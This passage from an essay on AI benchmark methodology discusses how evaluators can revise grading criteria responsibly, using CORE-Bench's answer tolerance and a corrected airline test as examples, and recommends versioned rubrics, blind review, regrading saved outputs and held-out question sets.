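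Evaluators who define in advance what they are measuring can still revise some criteria. CORE-Bench's designers had decided to measure whether agents could reproduce a paper's results, and an agent that answers 96.12 instead of 96.124991 has done that. Their definition gave them a reason to change the grader. A prior definition would have helped less with the airline test, where correcting the criteria meant deciding the policy's purpose.

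### Safeguards for revising a criterion

Evaluators can limit the damage from a bad revision by keeping every version of the criterion and stating which one produced each score. Hasanbeig and colleagues store each finished rubric with a hash, a short code calculated from the rubric's text, which changes if anyone edits that text. Evaluators can also publish scores under both versions, as Anthropic did for its corrected airline test, so that readers can see how the revision changed the scores.

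Reviewers of disputed answers shouldn't know which model wrote each one. Kapoor's team knew the answers it was checking came from Opus 4.5. A blind review would remove the models' names, mix answers from older and newer models, and include some answers the grader had passed, so that reviewers could find wrong passes as well as wrong failures. Hiding the model is easy with a short answer such as "96.12", but the style or tools in a long transcript may reveal it.

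The choice of tasks to review can also favour one model. Anthropic's guide advises evaluators to suspect a task that leading models fail every time over many attempts, because it is more likely to be broken than too hard. If evaluators applied this rule to models from several developers, it would not favour any one developer, but it would miss faulty tasks that some models pass.

When evaluators change a criterion, they should apply the new one to every earlier system. This needn't be expensive if they have kept the outputs. The CORE-Bench leaderboard offers a downloadable record of each entry's runs, so someone could regrade the old answers with a sensible tolerance without rerunning any model. Regrading saved outputs also ensures that any change in the scores comes from the criterion and not from a new attempt. Changing the harness does require new runs. The leaderboard's 49 entries cost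 about $4,800 in total, so many groups could afford to repeat them if the developers still offer the older models.

A revised criterion will suit the answers that prompted it, so evaluators also need to test it on new material. CORE-Bench's designers set aside questions about a different group of papers to use once an agent scored above 80%, a threshold they chose long before any model came near it. Kapoor's team announced in December 2025 that it would open this set for testing. Running the older models on it too, and checking every model's failures by hand, would show how much of Opus 4.5's lead is real.
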